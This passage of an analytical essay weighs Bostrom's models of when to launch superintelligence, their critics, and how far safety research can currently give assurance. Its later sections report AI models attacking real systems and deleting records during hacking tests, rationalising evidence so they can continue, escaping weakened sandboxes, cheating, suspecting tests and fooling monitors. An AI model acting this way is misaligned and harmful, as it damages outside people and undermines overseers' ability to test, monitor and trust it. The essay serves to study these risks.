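The threshold also depends on how much longer people live and how many of them benefit. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the average life, the threshold would be 33 percent. One commenter suggested that only billionaires might get the treatment. If one person in 100 got the full 1,400 years and everyone else still had 40, the threshold would fall to about 25 percent. That figure does not account for whether the gamble would be fair to the other 99.

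### How long to wait

Safety research may reduce the risk over time. Suppose the risk starts at p0 and falls at a steady rate r, so that after t years it is p0 × e^(−rt). Life expectancy with a launch after t years is then:

E(t) = (1 − e^(−m0 t)) / m0 + e^(−m0 t) × (1 − p0 e^(−rt)) / m1

The first part is the time people can expect to live before the launch. The second is the chance of surviving until the launch, times the chance that it succeeds, times life expectancy afterward. E(t) is highest where its slope is zero. If P is the risk at that moment, this happens when:

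m0 × (1 − P) = r × P + m1

The left side is the cost of waiting slightly longer, which is the chance of dying before a launch that would have succeeded. The right side is the benefit, which comes from the fall in risk and, to a much smaller extent, from the extra time people live before the launch. Solving for P gives the risk at which to launch:

P = (m0 − m1) / (r + m0)

If the risk is already below P, waiting does more harm than good. Otherwise the best delay is ln(p0/P) / r. The examples below illustrate this with a starting risk of 50 percent.

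| Yearly fall in risk | r | Launch when risk is | Best delay | Life expectancy with that delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.01 | already below 69% | none | 700 years |
| 10% | 0.105 | 19% | 9.4 years | 910 years |
| 50% | 0.69 | 3.4% | 3.9 years | 1,230 years |

These delays agree with the formula in Bostrom's appendix and with the results he published. A commenter who checked the rest of his results found one error. With a starting risk of 95 percent that falls by 1 percent a year, the best delay is 31.4 years, not 14.3.

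Very fast and very slow safety progress both favor an early launch. If the risk falls by 99 percent a year, one year of waiting removes nearly all of it, so there is little reason to wait longer. If it falls by 1 percent a year, a year of waiting cuts a 50 percent risk by only half a percentage point. During that year, each person has a 2.5 percent chance of dying, and in half of those cases an immediate launch would have succeeded. With a starting risk of 50 percent, the longest worthwhile delay is about 9.6 years, which occurs when the risk falls by about 8 percent a year.

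However, the model overestimates how many people would die during a short wait. It assumes a constant death rate of 2.5 percent a year, which matches an average of 40 remaining years, but the actual rate is low for most people and rises steeply with age. The 62 million people who die each year are only about 0.75 percent of the world's population. Using 0.75 percent in the formula lengthens the best delay from 9 years to 20 if the risk falls by 10 percent a year, and from zero to 26 years if it falls by 1 percent. The best delays probably lie between these figures and Bostrom's, because the people alive today would age during the wait, raising their death rate.

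### What people want from a longer life

In the basic model, a year of life is worth the same whether it comes next year or in a thousand years. Bostrom also tries a discount rate of 3 percent, which makes each year of life worth 3 percent less than the one before. He then supposes that life after a successful launch is twice as good as it is now. Finally, few people would accept a coin flip that either doubled their remaining life or killed them, so he allows for diminishing returns, meaning that ten extra years matter less to someone who already expects to live for centuries.

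The table shows the best delay from a starting risk of 50 percent. Each column keeps the changes made in the columns before it.

| Yearly fall in risk | Length of life only | 3% discount rate | Life twice as good | Diminishing returns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | none | 29.1 years | none | 4.4 years |
| 10% | 9.4 years | 11.3 years | 6.7 years | 8.4 years |
| 50% | 3.9 years | 3.9 years | 3.2 years | 3.6 years |
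| 99% | 11.9 months | 11.9 months | 10.6 months | 11.3 months |

If safety research progresses rapidly, people with quite different preferences should agree on the launch date to within a year. If it barely progresses, the answer can be anything from an immediate launch to a 29-year wait, so the model is little help in the case that worries pessimists most.

Discounting the future usually favors waiting, because it shrinks the value of the distant centuries that a launch might add. But if life after the launch would be much better, discounting also gives people a reason to launch sooner. Even an infinitely good future would not always justify launching immediately, because people have to survive the launch to enjoy it. With a 3 percent discount rate and risk falling by 10 percent a year, waiting is still better under Bostrom's formula whenever the risk is above 34 percent.

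The best date also varies from person to person. In the basic model, with a 50 percent risk that falls by 10 percent a year, someone with 10 years left to live should want a launch in about four months, while someone with 60 years left should want to wait almost 13 years. People who are poor or ill have less to lose and more to gain, so they should generally prefer an earlier date. Bostrom argues that a society that gives extra weight to the worst-off should therefore launch sooner than his averages suggest.

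Economists find a similar sensitivity to preferences when the benefit is wealth. In *The AI Dilemma*, Houlden (2024) explains a model by the economist Charles Jones in which people choose how long to run an AI that makes the economy grow unusually fast but carries some risk of extinction each year. Suppose the economy grows 10 percent a year, the yearly risk is 1 percent, and people initially value a year of life at six times their annual consumption. If the benefit of extra consumption shrinks slowly as people get richer (logarithmic utility), they should run the AI for 40 years and accept a 33 percent chance of extinction. If the benefit shrinks faster, in proportion to the square of consumption, they should stop after four and a half years, with a total risk of about 4 percent. Jones also found that people should accept far more risk if AI reduces mortality as well, which is the benefit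 Bostrom's argument depends on.

### Hurrying first and pausing later

Bostrom expects a burst of progress in safety research once AGI exists, because researchers can then test the real system and use it to help with the work. He expects progress to slow again once they have solved the easier problems.

In one of Bostrom's scenarios, AGI is five years away and the risk starts at 50 percent. The risk falls by 5 percent a year until AGI is available, when it stands at 39 percent. It then falls at a yearly rate of 70 percent for about four months and 25 percent for the following year, before slowing to 5 percent and eventually 2 percent. In Bostrom's model, the best time to launch is after a pause of 1.3 years, when the risk is down to 20 percent.

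If people could also control how fast AGI arrives, the best policy in the model would be to build it at once, pause for 1.3 years and launch at a 26 percent risk of extinction. Bostrom sums up this approach as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". In this example, the launch comes five years earlier, but the extinction risk is six percentage points higher.

The argument for hurrying depends on the burst of safety progress, and Bostrom assumed its size. If the risk kept falling by only 5 percent a year after AGI arrived, his other assumptions would put the best launch date more than five years away, so there would be no reason to hurry. The strategy also requires people to stop when AGI is ready to use, when the temptation to launch will be greatest. A society that hurried and then failed to pause would launch at a 50 percent risk.

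Bostrom also considers what happens if nobody knows how high the risk is. People then need a rule for responding to test results rather than a fixed launch date. In the five-year scenario, testing lengthens the average pause from 1.3 years to 3.2 and lowers the average risk at launch from 20 to 17 percent. In some other scenarios, good results allow an earlier launch. But he assumes that a system's chance of failing a test equals its true risk, whereas a real system might recognize the test and behave well until it was over. Testing is also worthless if decision-makers would launch regardless of the results.

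### How a pause can go wrong

Bostrom's calculations assume that people can choose a date and keep to it. Real attempts at a pause could make things worse. An early pause might seem pointless and leave people unwilling to pause again when it mattered. Rules with an exception for national security could push research into military programs, where fewer outsiders could check it. If campaigners warned of disaster and none came, people might take later warnings less seriously. Enforcement could require a powerful system of control that governments might then use for other purposes.

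He also worries that a temporary pause could become permanent. People who keep finding a reason to wait one more day may never launch, like a swimmer who stands beside cold water and never goes in. The same could happen if the people in charge were always young and healthy enough to benefit from waiting. His formula does not itself cause endless delay, as one commenter feared it would, because the risk falls during the wait while the level of risk acceptable for launch stays the same. Someone who starts with a nine-year wait should therefore have eight years left after one year.

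These dangers depend on who imposes the pause. Bostrom finds it relatively attractive for the leading developer to use up its lead on safety work, because this requires no new authority and is unlikely to become permanent. Such a pause would last only months, however. A government moratorium could last longer, but might also outlive its purpose. An international ban would be the hardest to escape, so it would be the most effective at preventing a race but also the most likely to become permanent.

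One critic in the forum discussion replied that many of these examples describe pauses that fail, and that the chance of failure is no reason to speed up. This is a fair reply to anyone who uses Bostrom's list to argue for racing. The list can still help people design a pause, because several of the problems have remedies, such as including military projects in the pause and agreeing in advance on what would end it.

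### People who do not exist yet

Bostrom reached a very different conclusion when he counted everyone who might ever live. In *Astronomical Waste* (2003), he argued that every year of delay in developing advanced technology means forgoing vast numbers of happy lives that a civilization spread across the universe could support. But he concluded that people who want to maximize total happiness should care most about making sure this future happens at all. If a good future would last a billion years, starting it a year late loses a billionth of it, so cutting the risk of losing all of it by one percentage point is worth a delay of ten million years.

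Humanity might not survive such a delay, since nuclear war or an engineered pandemic could end it first. Bostrom cites a 2021 model by Binder that weighs this background danger against the risk of the launch. Binder's rule is to launch when the chance of success is growing, in proportional terms, no faster than the yearly chance of extinction from other causes. If that yearly chance is h and the launch risk falls at rate r, the rule becomes:

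P = h / (r + h)

This is almost the same as Bostrom's 2026 formula, but it uses the yearly risk of human extinction instead of a person's yearly risk of death. The values of h below are invented, and the starting risk is again 50 percent.

| Yearly fall in launch risk | Delay for existing people | Delay if h is 0.1% | Delay if h is 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | none | 170 years | 3 months |
| 10% | 9.4 years | 38 years | 17 years |
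| 50% | 3.9 years | 8.4 years | 5.1 years |

Much of the disagreement between Bostrom's two papers therefore comes from which deaths count as a loss. Someone who cares about humanity's survival should wait far longer than someone who cares only about people alive today, unless other dangers are severe. A long wait also may not be possible, because an international deal might collapse well before 38 years had passed.

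Counting future generations can also favor moving faster. Bostrom cites a 2020 paper by Leopold Aschenbrenner, who argues that humanity may be in an especially dangerous period, able to build terrible weapons but not yet rich enough to spend heavily on protection. Faster growth could shorten that period and improve humanity's long-run chances, even if it added some danger now.

The value of the future may also be smaller than the billion-year example suggests. Harris summarizes a paper by the philosopher David Thorstad, who finds that the case for reducing existential risk is weaker when the risk is higher. If humanity faced a 0.1 percent chance of extinction every year forever, it would last only 1,000 more years on average, so surviving any one danger would be worth far less. Binder's model avoids this problem by assuming that a successful launch removes the danger for good.

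### Objections to counting only the living

The mathematician Olle Häggström found Bostrom's paper reckless. In *Full speed ahead!*, he objects that the paper ignores future generations and treats people as if they cared only about their own well-being. He thinks an ordinary person would refuse a 1,000-year life if it came with a 1 percent risk of an AI catastrophe in 2030. He would want a solid majority of the world's population to consent before anyone launched superintelligence, and he calls it shockingly elitist that Bostrom doesn't mention consent.

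The comparison with surgery is also weakest on consent, because a patient who accepts a dangerous operation risks their own life, while a company that launches superintelligence risks everyone's. In the forum discussion, Jan Kulveit made the related point that the analysis leaves the decision to a planner and doesn't account for the patient's own preferences. Bostrom replied that working out the trade-offs can help whoever makes the decision, and that the real decision will probably come from a process that is neither ideal nor fully legitimate.

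Kulveit added that a count of healthy years leaves out other things people want, such as happy lives for their children and a world that doesn't end. Bostrom had considered concern for family. Older people may accept a delay for their grandchildren's sake and younger people may want to hurry for their parents' sake, but he expects the two to roughly cancel out. He admitted that a wish for humanity to continue would need a separate analysis.

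Another commenter tried a rough version of that analysis, assuming that people would give up 10 percent of their life expectancy for future generations. If the risk starts at 20 percent and falls by 10 percent a year, the purely selfish choice is to launch after eight months, with a life expectancy of 1,120 years. Giving up a tenth of that lengthens the wait to 11 years, which lowers the risk of extinction from about 19 percent to 6 percent and still leaves a life expectancy of about 1,000 years. Even a modest concern for humanity's future therefore lengthens Bostrom's short delay to about the one Plan A proposes.

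People disagree about how common concern for future people is. One commenter cited falling birth rates and a survey in which people, when asked directly, did not consider human extinction uniquely bad. Bostrom thought governments behaved more as if they served existing citizens than all possible future people equally. A critic replied that caring less about future people is very different from not caring whether there are any, and that almost any politician would be horrified if everyone became infertile. The critic's argument is better, because the 10 percent sacrifice requires much less than equal concern for future people.

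Häggström accuses Bostrom of giving himself a "deniability clause", because Bostrom can say he was only working out what one moral view implies. Bostrom did tell his critics that he would not endorse the view on its own, but considered it one part of a more plausible position and worth examining separately. He also writes in the paper that its models do not by themselves support any particular policy. But some of the paper's most quotable lines, including the comparison with surgery, appear without that caveat, and Häggström fears that policymakers will take them literally.

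The model counts death as the worst outcome. A commenter pointed out that a launch could instead leave people alive but permanently enslaved, by AI or by whoever controlled it. Including outcomes worse than death would lower the acceptable risk and lengthen the delay.

Other critics thought Bostrom had paid too little attention to ways of living longer without superintelligence. He does model a sharp fall in death rates before launch, and finds that it can lengthen the best delay considerably. If people expected the rate of age-related decline to drop by 90 percent within five years, he thinks it might make sense to wait 50 years. But he never estimates how likely such a breakthrough is, although he models safety progress in great detail. Even if ordinary medicine only doubled average remaining life, to 80 years, the best delay in the basic model would rise from 9 years to 15, if the risk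 starts at 50 percent and falls by 10 percent a year.

Bostrom agreed that progress in longevity medicine would be a good reason to wait longer, but said it had been slow so far and that new treatments might be too expensive to help most people soon. He was more hopeful about cryonics, which preserves people after death in the hope of reviving them. He thought there was a decent chance that current methods already preserve people well enough, but very few people sign up. AI short of superintelligence might speed up medical research, which he counted as another reason to pause late. Supporters of a long slowdown also have a reason to fund research on aging, since postponing deaths would reduce the harm done by waiting.

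## How close safety research is to giving assurance today

How long anyone should wait depends on how dangerous the next system would be and how quickly research is reducing that danger. Nobody can yet measure either with much confidence. Ajeya Cotra, whose work at METR is closely related to such measurement, writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that there are no settled methods for measuring whether increasingly powerful AI might try to undermine human control.

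A model could be completely safe even if its developers had no good way of knowing it. On the latest evidence, the behavior of Anthropic's models has improved, but it has become harder to show that they will keep behaving well.

### A claim of low risk

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argued in August that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models was low as of July. Its reasons were that the models probably aren't hiding strong abilities from testers, that the misalignment Anthropic knows about should do little harm, and that severe, unnoticed misalignment affecting nearly everything a model does is "very unlikely".

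Anthropic supports the last claim with its experience with earlier models and with training processes designed to go wrong, the way it trained these models, and its tests of their alignment. It says each line of evidence makes such misalignment only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely", so the stronger conclusion depends on combining them. Suppose someone starts at even odds of misalignment and each of the four lines of evidence favors safety by three to one. The chance of misalignment falls to 1.2 percent if the four are independent, but only to 25 percent if one blind spot could have produced them all.

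Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, assessed this argument for METR. Their best guess was that the risk was low, mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and less because of safeguards and alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. After seeing examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version, they also thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

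The reason for their agreement matters because it won't last. The risk is roughly a product:

P(catastrophe) = P(misaligned) × P(capable of it, if misaligned) × P(safeguards fail, if both)

With invented values of 20 percent, 1 percent and 50 percent, the risk is 0.1 percent. If the chance that a later model is capable of causing a catastrophe rises from 1 percent to 50 percent, with the other values unchanged, the risk is 5 percent. Alignment and safeguards would together have to become fifty times better to keep the risk at 0.1 percent. At the pace METR measured in November, the length of task that models can complete has grown about 2.5 times since mid-July.

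A model's limited ability is reassuring only if testers have measured it correctly. Kumari, in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*, reports Anthropic's concern that a model might deliberately do worse on a test of dangerous abilities, whether because someone told it to or because it chose to.

METR's review was fairly light. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from the internal version of the report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed any part of it. Anthropic removed nothing, and the reviewers didn't change their conclusions. But critics doubt that METR can act as a check on a company whose cooperation it needs, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). Anthropic has since promised to give six METR staff access much like an employee's, though it can decide how long that arrangement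 lasts.

### Models that entered real systems

The best evidence of what misaligned behavior looks like in practice comes from four accidents. Before releasing a model, Anthropic tests how well it can hack by asking it to retrieve a secret from a simulated computer network. In four of these exercises, an outside partner mistakenly left the model connected to the real internet, although the model had been told it had no internet access.

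| Model | What it did | How it treated signs that the systems were real |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious software package that 15 outside systems installed, then entered a security company's database | Kept writing that it was in a simulation |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Took user data from a real company with the same name as its fictional target, and deleted records | Accepted that the company was real, but assumed it was part of the exercise |
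| Internal research model | Broke into other people's accounts | Decided it was on a copy of the whole internet, then stopped when it saw that this was wrong |
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into outside systems | Had been unable to abort its task (Anthropic has studied this case less) |

In July, Anthropic initially treated these as operational failures. The models had apparently attacked real targets because they believed the targets were simulated. In its September assessment, Anthropic withdrew that explanation and wrote that it had relied too heavily on the models' statements about their beliefs.

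Anthropic changed its mind after experiments in which researchers restarted Mythos 5 from points during the incident and edited what it saw to make it clearer that the internet was real. The model became more willing to admit that it might do harm, but it kept attacking until the evidence was unambiguous. Other copies of Mythos 5, which saw the same computer outputs without the history of the task, were much more likely to recognize a real system. Anthropic concluded that the model had interpreted the evidence in whatever way let it continue, which the company calls biased reasoning. It also found that the model was reckless, meaning that it was willing to keep pursuing a task even when this could cause harm.

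The research model's decision to stop looks better, but it may have been luck. When researchers reran parts of that incident, the model usually continued the attack.

Anthropic found no sign that the models pursued any goal beyond the exercise, coordinated with other copies or tried to hide what they had done. So the incidents are evidence of misaligned behavior, but not of the long-term scheming that most takeover scenarios involve. The safeguards that normally block hacking would have stopped the three incidents Anthropic studied in depth, but it had switched them off, as is usual in such tests.

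The incidents are worse news for assurance. Anthropic's tests before release did not reveal misalignment this severe because they had never included a hacking exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no permitted solution. Anthropic's first search, of about 141,000 records, missed the fourth incident. Staff found it in August while collecting records for METR, and a wider search of 481 million records found no others as serious. Anthropic also could not identify a single root cause of the biased reasoning.

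A wrong internet setting doesn't explain every such case. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access for a similar exercise. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model took unauthorized actions affecting real people and organizations in nine of 43 runs (21 percent).

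Later models have done better. In a simulation of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 was willing to do something severely harmful about 80 percent of the time, compared with about 30 percent for Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. In November, Help Net Security reported on a different test, in which Anthropic deliberately weakened the sandbox meant to confine the model. Mythos 5.2 used files or credentials from outside the sandbox in 3.1 percent of scenarios, compared with 39 percent for Mythos 5 and 3.3 percent for Opus 5.5. Anthropic rated the risk of unsafe high-stakes behavior from Mythos 5.2 as low.

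### When a model suspects a test

A drop from 39 percent to 3.1 percent would be excellent evidence if the model behaved the same whether or not it suspected it was being tested. Mythos 5.2 voices such suspicions more often than other recent Claude models, and Anthropic admits that this makes its behavior in real use harder to predict. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that, in the institute's own testing, a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96 percent of cases.

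Suppose testers run 1,000 scenarios without a failure. Normally they could be 95 percent confident that the failure rate is below about 0.3 percent. But if the model suspected a test in 96 percent of the runs, only the other 40 show how it behaves when it doesn't suspect one. With 40 runs, the testers could only be confident that the failure rate in those conditions is below about 7.5 percent. They would need 25,000 runs in total to lower that limit to 0.3 percent. These figures also assume that the model mentions its suspicion whenever it has one.

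A pass is also weaker evidence about the model as a whole if the model suspects a test. In another invented example, one model in ten is dangerous. The test catches 90 percent of dangerous models that don't suspect it, but dangerous models that suspect a test always behave well.

| How often a dangerous model suspects the test | Chance that a model which passes is dangerous |
|---|---|
| Never | 1.1% |
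| Half the time | 5.8% |
| 96% of the time | 9.7% |

In the last case, the developers have learned almost nothing from the test, since they began with a 10 percent chance. The example is deliberately harsh. A well-aligned model may also notice that it is being tested and behave exactly as it would have anyway. A high rate of suspicion therefore makes good behavior in the test weaker evidence that a model is safe, but it is not evidence that the model is dangerous.

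Suspicion can also distort results in the other direction, because a model that thinks nothing is real may do things it would refuse to do to real people. In Anthropic's simulation of the Mythos 5 incident, the newer models took harmful actions only after correctly stating that their surroundings were simulated. They might have stopped on the real internet, but Mythos 5 had written the same thing while attacking real systems, so nobody can simply discount the 30 percent.

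In its March review of Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) had already warned that a model's awareness of being tested might weaken the results of alignment tests. More realistic tests would help, and Anthropic is working on them, but it concedes that its ways of measuring this awareness are imperfect. Ordinary choices in test design also matter. In *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading*, Ryan quotes the company's caution that "a safety claim is only as sound as the eval behind it". Even changing the order of the answers in a multiple-choice test can change a model's score.

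If tests before release can't settle whether a model is safe, developers can monitor what it does in use. They usually have another AI read the model's actions and the reasoning it writes as it works. Some of Anthropic's monitors did well when the company tested them on the incidents, and its new system for blocking actions in real time reliably caught this kind of behavior. But one monitor that reads a model's reasoning afterwards would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the model's biased reasoning also misled the monitor.

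Monitoring also seems to be getting harder. In May, *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues) drew on 25 expert interviews and expected people's ability to oversee AI to erode unless someone intervened. By December, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) had found that many of the properties that make it possible to monitor models were weakening, some faster than the institute had expected.

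Asking the model directly doesn't work well either. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* describes an AISI study in which all five models tested, from OpenAI and Anthropic, sometimes broke the rules of hacking exercises without being prompted to. When AISI asked them about it afterwards, their answers described the behaviour as wrong in fewer than half of cases.

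### Will present methods extend to stronger systems?

In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Sam Bowman, Misha Wagner, Fabien Roger and Holden Karnofsky made a careful case that existing methods were good enough for the models Anthropic had deployed by summer 2025. They concluded that these models carried a "very low, but not fully negligible" risk of misaligned actions that contribute substantially to a later catastrophe. The conclusion covers only those models, and extending it to stronger ones requires a reason to think alignment training will keep pace.

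The best such reason is that training seems to affect misbehavior more than raw ability does. The five models AISI tested cheated in between 7.8 and 14.1 percent of runs. AISI found no clear link between ability and cheating, and concluded that the details of training, including alignment training, made a substantial difference. Anthropic found that biased reasoning had generally declined across its released models. Adding more alignment exercises to training reduced it further on a test kept separate from those exercises, which suggests that the models learned something more general than the exercises. Biased reasoning also didn't become more common during training, as it probably would have if training directly rewarded it.

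Paul Christiano expects these methods to fail. He helped invent learning from human feedback, the technique that made ChatGPT possible, and he sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, though he speaks only for himself. *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026) presents the November lectures in which he explained his reasons. He argues that rewarding models for high scores during training produces models that pursue high scores, and cheating is sometimes the easiest way to get one. When developers penalize the cheating they find, a model may stop, but sometimes it learns to cheat more cleverly.

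Christiano thinks the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face followed nearly the same course as an attempted takeover would. The agents had not come to see humans as obstacles and did not want to take over completely. He calls the available fixes promising but partial, and thinks none can be relied on yet.

His argument explains why cheating might survive training, but it doesn't establish that cheating grows into a wish for power. In Anthropic's four incidents, the models kept to the exercise, sometimes for more than a day. But the record doesn't show steady progress either. Mythos 5 behaved much worse than the other models in Anthropic's comparison, and the company released it without knowing this. Once a single model can cause a catastrophe, a fall in average misbehavior gives little assurance if one bad generation can still appear among several good ones. Anthropic says that cheating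 in training becomes harder to reduce as models advance, which is one reason it wants to slow AI development.

The two sides predict different futures. Christiano sees a high risk of an AI takeover within three years and some risk within six to 12 months. He thinks the chance of a takeover would be about 50% if developers built AI as quickly and easily as they could. He admits that these are subjective judgments, not based on a model or comparable past events. Mother Jones reports that most people who worry about such risks still expect them to be a few years away, and that many of the premises are strongly disputed. Someone who thinks present methods will keep working on stronger models should expect serious incidents to become rarer, even as companies give those models more freedom.

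Both sides can expect test scores to improve in the meantime, so better scores alone won't settle the disagreement. In about 36 of every 100 scenarios, Mythos 5.2 behaved well where Mythos 5 would have broken out of its sandbox. If Mythos 5.2 behaved well in a tenth of those 36 only because it suspected a test, its breakout rate without that suspicion would be about 6.7 percent, more than double its measured rate but still far below Mythos 5's 39 percent. If suspicion accounts for most of the improvement, Christiano is closer to the truth. Better evidence would come from behavior in real use and from tests that researchers design only after they have finished training a model.

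Christiano leads the Alignment Research Center, which is developing a theoretical backup in case today's methods fail completely. In 2013, theory was the main plan and imperfect safeguards were the fallback. That order is now reversed at the leading companies.

### How much work is left

Plans to automate research or slow AI development allow between four years (OpenAI) and several decades (MIRI) for the remaining work. These figures partly reflect beliefs about what a company or a treaty could deliver, so they are a poor guide to how long the research would take.

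Estimating how close safety research is to giving assurance requires a way to measure safety, a level that counts as good enough and a rate of progress toward it, all of which are in dispute. With the sandbox test as the measure and one failure in a million scenarios as the target, about four more generations would be needed if each improves as much as Mythos 5.2 did on Mythos 5, and about 165 if each improves only as much as Mythos 5.2 did on Opus 5.5. A model could also reach the target without being safe, since the test covers one kind of misbehavior and the model may recognize that it is being tested.

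Cotra makes the same complaint about alignment benchmarks in general. Companies report their scores, but outsiders can't easily tell whether training made a model safer or just taught it to do well on the benchmark. She thinks it is hard to put a confident limit on the risk even a few months ahead. If she is right, it is also hard to predict when the safety work will be finished.

The amount of safety work left also grows as models become more capable, because a method that makes Mythos 5.2 safe may not be enough for its successor. If AI speeds up capability research more than safety research, the remaining work could increase even in a year of record progress on safety.

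The people and money devoted to safety are hard to count because some safety work also serves commercial goals. An engineer who stops a model from cheating on coding tasks makes it both safer and easier to sell, and a company can put that salary in either budget. Cotra reports that OpenAI and Anthropic have both slowed part of their training to improve safety. That may have cost them more than many research grants, but it wouldn't appear in a count of grants or researchers. Public funding, such as the UK government's support for research through its Alignment Project, is easier to identify. As AI systems do more of the research, the number of people will matter less, and the share of computing power that companies give to safety will matter more.
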